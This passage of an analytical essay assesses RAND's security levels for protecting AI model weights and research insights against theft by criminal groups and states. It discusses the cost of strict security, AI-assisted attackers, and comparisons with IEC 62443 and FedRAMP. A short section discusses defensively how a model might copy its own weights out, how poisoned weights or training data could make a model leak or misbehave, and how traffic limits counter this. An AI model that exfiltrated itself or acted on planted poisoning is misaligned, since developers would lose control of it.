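Nevo rejects both extremes of expert opinion. He thinks the evidence clearly rules out the view that standard industry practice can stop every state. He also thinks it is an overstatement to say that nothing can, because countries are known to have wanted some pieces of information and failed to get them. That is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but he gave no examples, and a document that a few officials keep in a safe is easier to protect than weights that serve customers all day. His better argument is that security can be improved even though it can't be perfect. A developer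 that aimed for SL5 and fell short would still reduce the number of states able to steal its weights.

If the sceptics are right, developers should put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft, which RAND left out of its levels. But they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail, which few companies will want to do in a safety framework.

SL5 may turn out to be both necessary for a model and unattainable. In that case, nobody could yet hold the model securely, and its developer would have to decide whether to train it anyway, but this would not be a fault in the scale.

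One fault in the scale is that it has no level for attacks larger than OC5, which covers operations of up to roughly 1,000 people and $1 billion. A state that expected a stolen model to decide its rivalry with another power might spend far more than that.

### Ideas, tampering and models that copy themselves

A developer at SL5 could still lose its research methods to a spy or run a model that somebody had secretly altered. RAND also did not design the levels to stop a model from copying itself out. It excluded these dangers deliberately, but a company that uses the levels as its main measure of security may forget that.

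RAND has since dealt with research methods at length in a report of 20 July 2026, in which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the 2024 scheme to these methods, which they call "algorithmic insights". Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of unpublished techniques could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. The thief would still need computers, data and capable engineers, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. But the techniques can also improve every later model.

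Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to these insights and count 38 of them as inherited from the weights report, though the two lists don't match entry for entry. Theirs drops distillation and adds seduction, for example. The six routes they count as new include former employees, people who coax secrets out of researchers in conversation, and someone looking over a researcher's shoulder in a café. Their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same classes of attacker as the 2024 report. Each level includes RAND's measures for weights at the same-numbered level and adds others.

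| Level | How the company separates its ideas | Examples of other added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No separation | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Encrypted disks, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and lists of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research, software that flags unusual behaviour by staff |
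| ISL4 | Encryption keeps compartments apart, even from privileged users | Isolated networks, strict rules on foreign travel, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected ideas, living quarters on site |

Compartments are the main difference from the weights report. They make sense because a company can't gather its ideas on one server, but they also hinder research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different fields. RAND acknowledges that this makes the ISL5 rule against working in several compartments particularly difficult.

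The insight levels are also based on expert opinion. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, half of them remotely, and only one was listed as a specialist in AI research. They rated each route on a two-point scale, and RAND combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A middling score may therefore reflect disagreement among the experts rather than an even chance that the attack would succeed.

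The new report does little about tampering, since it too focuses mainly on secrecy. SecurityWeek points out that altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong and, in extreme cases, dangerous. Some of RAND's 2024 measures would help. At SL3, for instance, companies frequently compare their systems with a trusted configuration, and a second person must approve sensitive actions. But limiting outgoing traffic, one of the best defences against theft, doesn't work against tampering, because a saboteur may only need to get a small change in.

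The same limit works much better against a model that tries to copy itself out, because the model has to move its own weights. Of the dangers RAND left out, this is probably the one its existing measures cover best. When RAND's researchers studied insights, their scheme for coding the workshop discussions included a category for a misaligned AI that causes data to leak, but no such route appears among the final 44. The nearest entries concern coding assistants that reveal secrets to the wrong employee, and attackers who poison training data so that a model will later leak information.

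RAND now uses the name "SL" for two scales, and it says a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A claim of "SL4" is therefore ambiguous unless the company specifies the scale.

### When AI supplies the skill

RAND describes its attackers by human effort, such as one amateur working for several days or ten professionals working for several months. An AI system that can write attacks changes what a person can do in that time.

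Nevo and colleagues warned that their scores estimated feasibility at the time of writing and that some might change substantially. Toolkits such as Metasploit already let people with very little expertise search a system for a wide range of known flaws. But RAND assumes that from SL3 upwards attackers may have zero-days, which exploit unknown flaws, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the market price of one at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker, with $10,000 in total, could at best spend it all on the cheapest, while an OC3 group with $1 million could afford several of the cheaper ones.

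A model that finds zero-days for a few hundred dollars would remove much of that difference. OpenAI's Astra can already find such flaws, and anyone who stole a similar model could use it to steal another.

AI can also turn a specialist's technique into a tool. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about research in which a phone's microphone recorded someone typing a password on a nearby computer, and deep learning identified the keys from their sound. An attacker with the software would still need to get it onto the phone, but would not need to know anything about acoustics.

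On one reading of RAND's definitions, the levels set in 2024 remain accurate even if AI lets many more people reach each class of operation, though a given level would then no longer stop all the same people. OC3 covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the work of ten experienced professionals. If one amateur with an AI system can do what those ten could do in 2024, the amateur's operation belongs in OC3. SL3 should still stop that operation, but SL2 was never meant to.

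AI that is good at hacking would weaken the case for any framework that matches security to the kind of person who might steal a model. Google DeepMind's argument that would-be bioterrorists would be bad at stealing models, for example, is weaker if a small cell can use such an AI.

On another reading, OC3 means ten professionals as they are today, with whatever AI they can get. Each class then contains the same people as before, but AI has made them more capable, and a list of measures from 2024 may not stop them. RAND doesn't say which reading it intends. It could clarify this by dating its classes or by stating what AI assistance it assumes at each level.

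AI helps attackers less at the top of the scale. It can't give a criminal gang legal immunity, access to a country's communications network or a spy who has worked at the target for five years. States can also obtain zero-days by decree. Nevo says China requires researchers and organisations with a presence there to report any flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. The gap between OC2 and OC3 is therefore likely to shrink faster than the gap between OC3 and OC4.

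Defenders also improve. Nevo mentions a 15-year-old who hacked the US Department of Defense in 1999, and thinks a teenager would be quite unlikely to manage that alone today. Defenders outpaced amateurs over those 25 years, at least at that target. AI could help them do so again, but only if companies fix flaws faster than attackers find them. RAND's lists need regular revision either way. The 2026 report adds measures for insights but doesn't update the 2024 scores for weights.

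### What strict security costs and who can afford it

Nevo and colleagues say that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. Their experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration most, and estimates of both the benefits and the drawbacks varied widely.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a narrower disagreement about protecting insights. Experts who wanted strong protection and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that security was needed and that strong protection would be very expensive. They differed over whether the benefit was worth the cost in a particular company. Some cybersecurity specialists questioned the value of soundproof rooms and shielding against radio leaks, while people with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential for defending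 against states.

Strict security can cause a company to lose time in a race. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and strict isolation slows its research by 20 per cent. If the rival works at the developer's old speed, the lead shrinks by a fifth of a month each month and disappears after two and a half years. If isolation halved the developer's pace, the lead would last only one year. A developer might conclude that adopting strict security would give the lead to a company that doesn't adopt it.

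But a theft could suddenly end the lead. Nevo thinks stolen weights might advance a thief by years. A developer that skips isolation to stay in front is betting that nobody will steal the model while it matters, and the further ahead it is, the more reason it has to worry. The argument from speed is stronger for companies in the middle of the field, whose models are less attractive to steal.

The cost can also be a heavier burden for smaller developers. Guards, isolated networks and specialist security staff cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. If SL4 cost $500 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion and 25 per cent at one with $2 billion. A rule that required SL4 could therefore protect the largest developers from competition.

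There are two good answers to the objection that small companies could not meet the higher levels. Developers' frameworks reserve those levels for models that cross a dangerous threshold, so a small company with models below that threshold would not have to meet them. Smaller companies can also rent some of their security from cloud providers. But some of the largest providers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop frontier models, so a start-up that rented SL4 security from one of them would be trusting a competitor with its weights.

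The cost objection is much weaker below SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies have probably already adopted the measures in the first two insight levels, and they compare the third to what security-conscious defence contractors do. Even if SL4 is expensive, that is not a good reason to neglect these measures.

### Would an existing standard do better?

RAND's scheme lacks a system for outsiders to verify compliance, which two older schemes have. IEC 62443, an industrial standard that also grades security by the attacker it must withstand, has an established certification system, and FedRAMP relies on independent assessors.

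| | RAND's levels | IEC 62443 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | The attacker's people, time, money and access | The attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation | The harm a breach would do |
| Levels | SL1 to SL5 | SL 1 to SL 4 | Low, Moderate and High |
| Designed for | AI model weights | Factories, power stations and similar plants | Cloud services that federal agencies use |
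| Covers tampering and outages | Only incidentally | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment | None built in | Certification is available | An independent assessor tests the controls |

In IEC 62443, the first level covers accidental or casual breaches. The second covers deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources and generic skills. The third covers attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and the fourth raises the resources to extensive and adds high motivation. These descriptions are vaguer than RAND's, since "moderate resources" could mean almost any budget. The top level also doesn't separate a state's routine operations from its top-priority ones, which is the distinction that matters most for a model able to automate AI research.

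AI developers could immediately borrow one idea from the industrial standard, which distinguishes between the level an operator is aiming for, the level its equipment is capable of, and the level it has achieved. Google's framework names only targets, and so do Anthropic's references to SL4. If a developer said that its target was SL3 and its achieved level was SL2, readers would learn more than they do from either company's current wording.

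The shared abbreviation can cause confusion. An engineer who moves from a power company to an AI developer may already know "SL 3" as the level for attackers with moderate resources, and could think a promise of SL3 means the same thing. Developers can avoid this by writing "RAND SL3", as the drafts of the EU Code did.

FedRAMP has the advantage of outside checks. In its traditional process, an accredited assessor tests a service's controls, the government decides whether to authorise the service, and monitoring continues afterwards. The provider usually hires and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient, but this is still better than a developer assessing itself.

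FedRAMP sets its levels by the harm that would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked the data. A High rating therefore indicates how much the information matters and how many controls protect it, but not which attackers those controls would stop. AI developers already grade harm with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. They still need a way to describe the attackers who might steal their model weights, which FedRAMP doesn't provide.

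Complying with established standards does not guarantee protection against states. Nevo and colleagues list Google, Microsoft, American nuclear power plants and several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. They also cite the US intelligence community's judgement that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and infer that those industries' security requirements and resources are not enough to keep states out consistently. A developer that replaced RAND's levels with either older standard would gain an outside check but would know less precisely which attackers it was protecting against.
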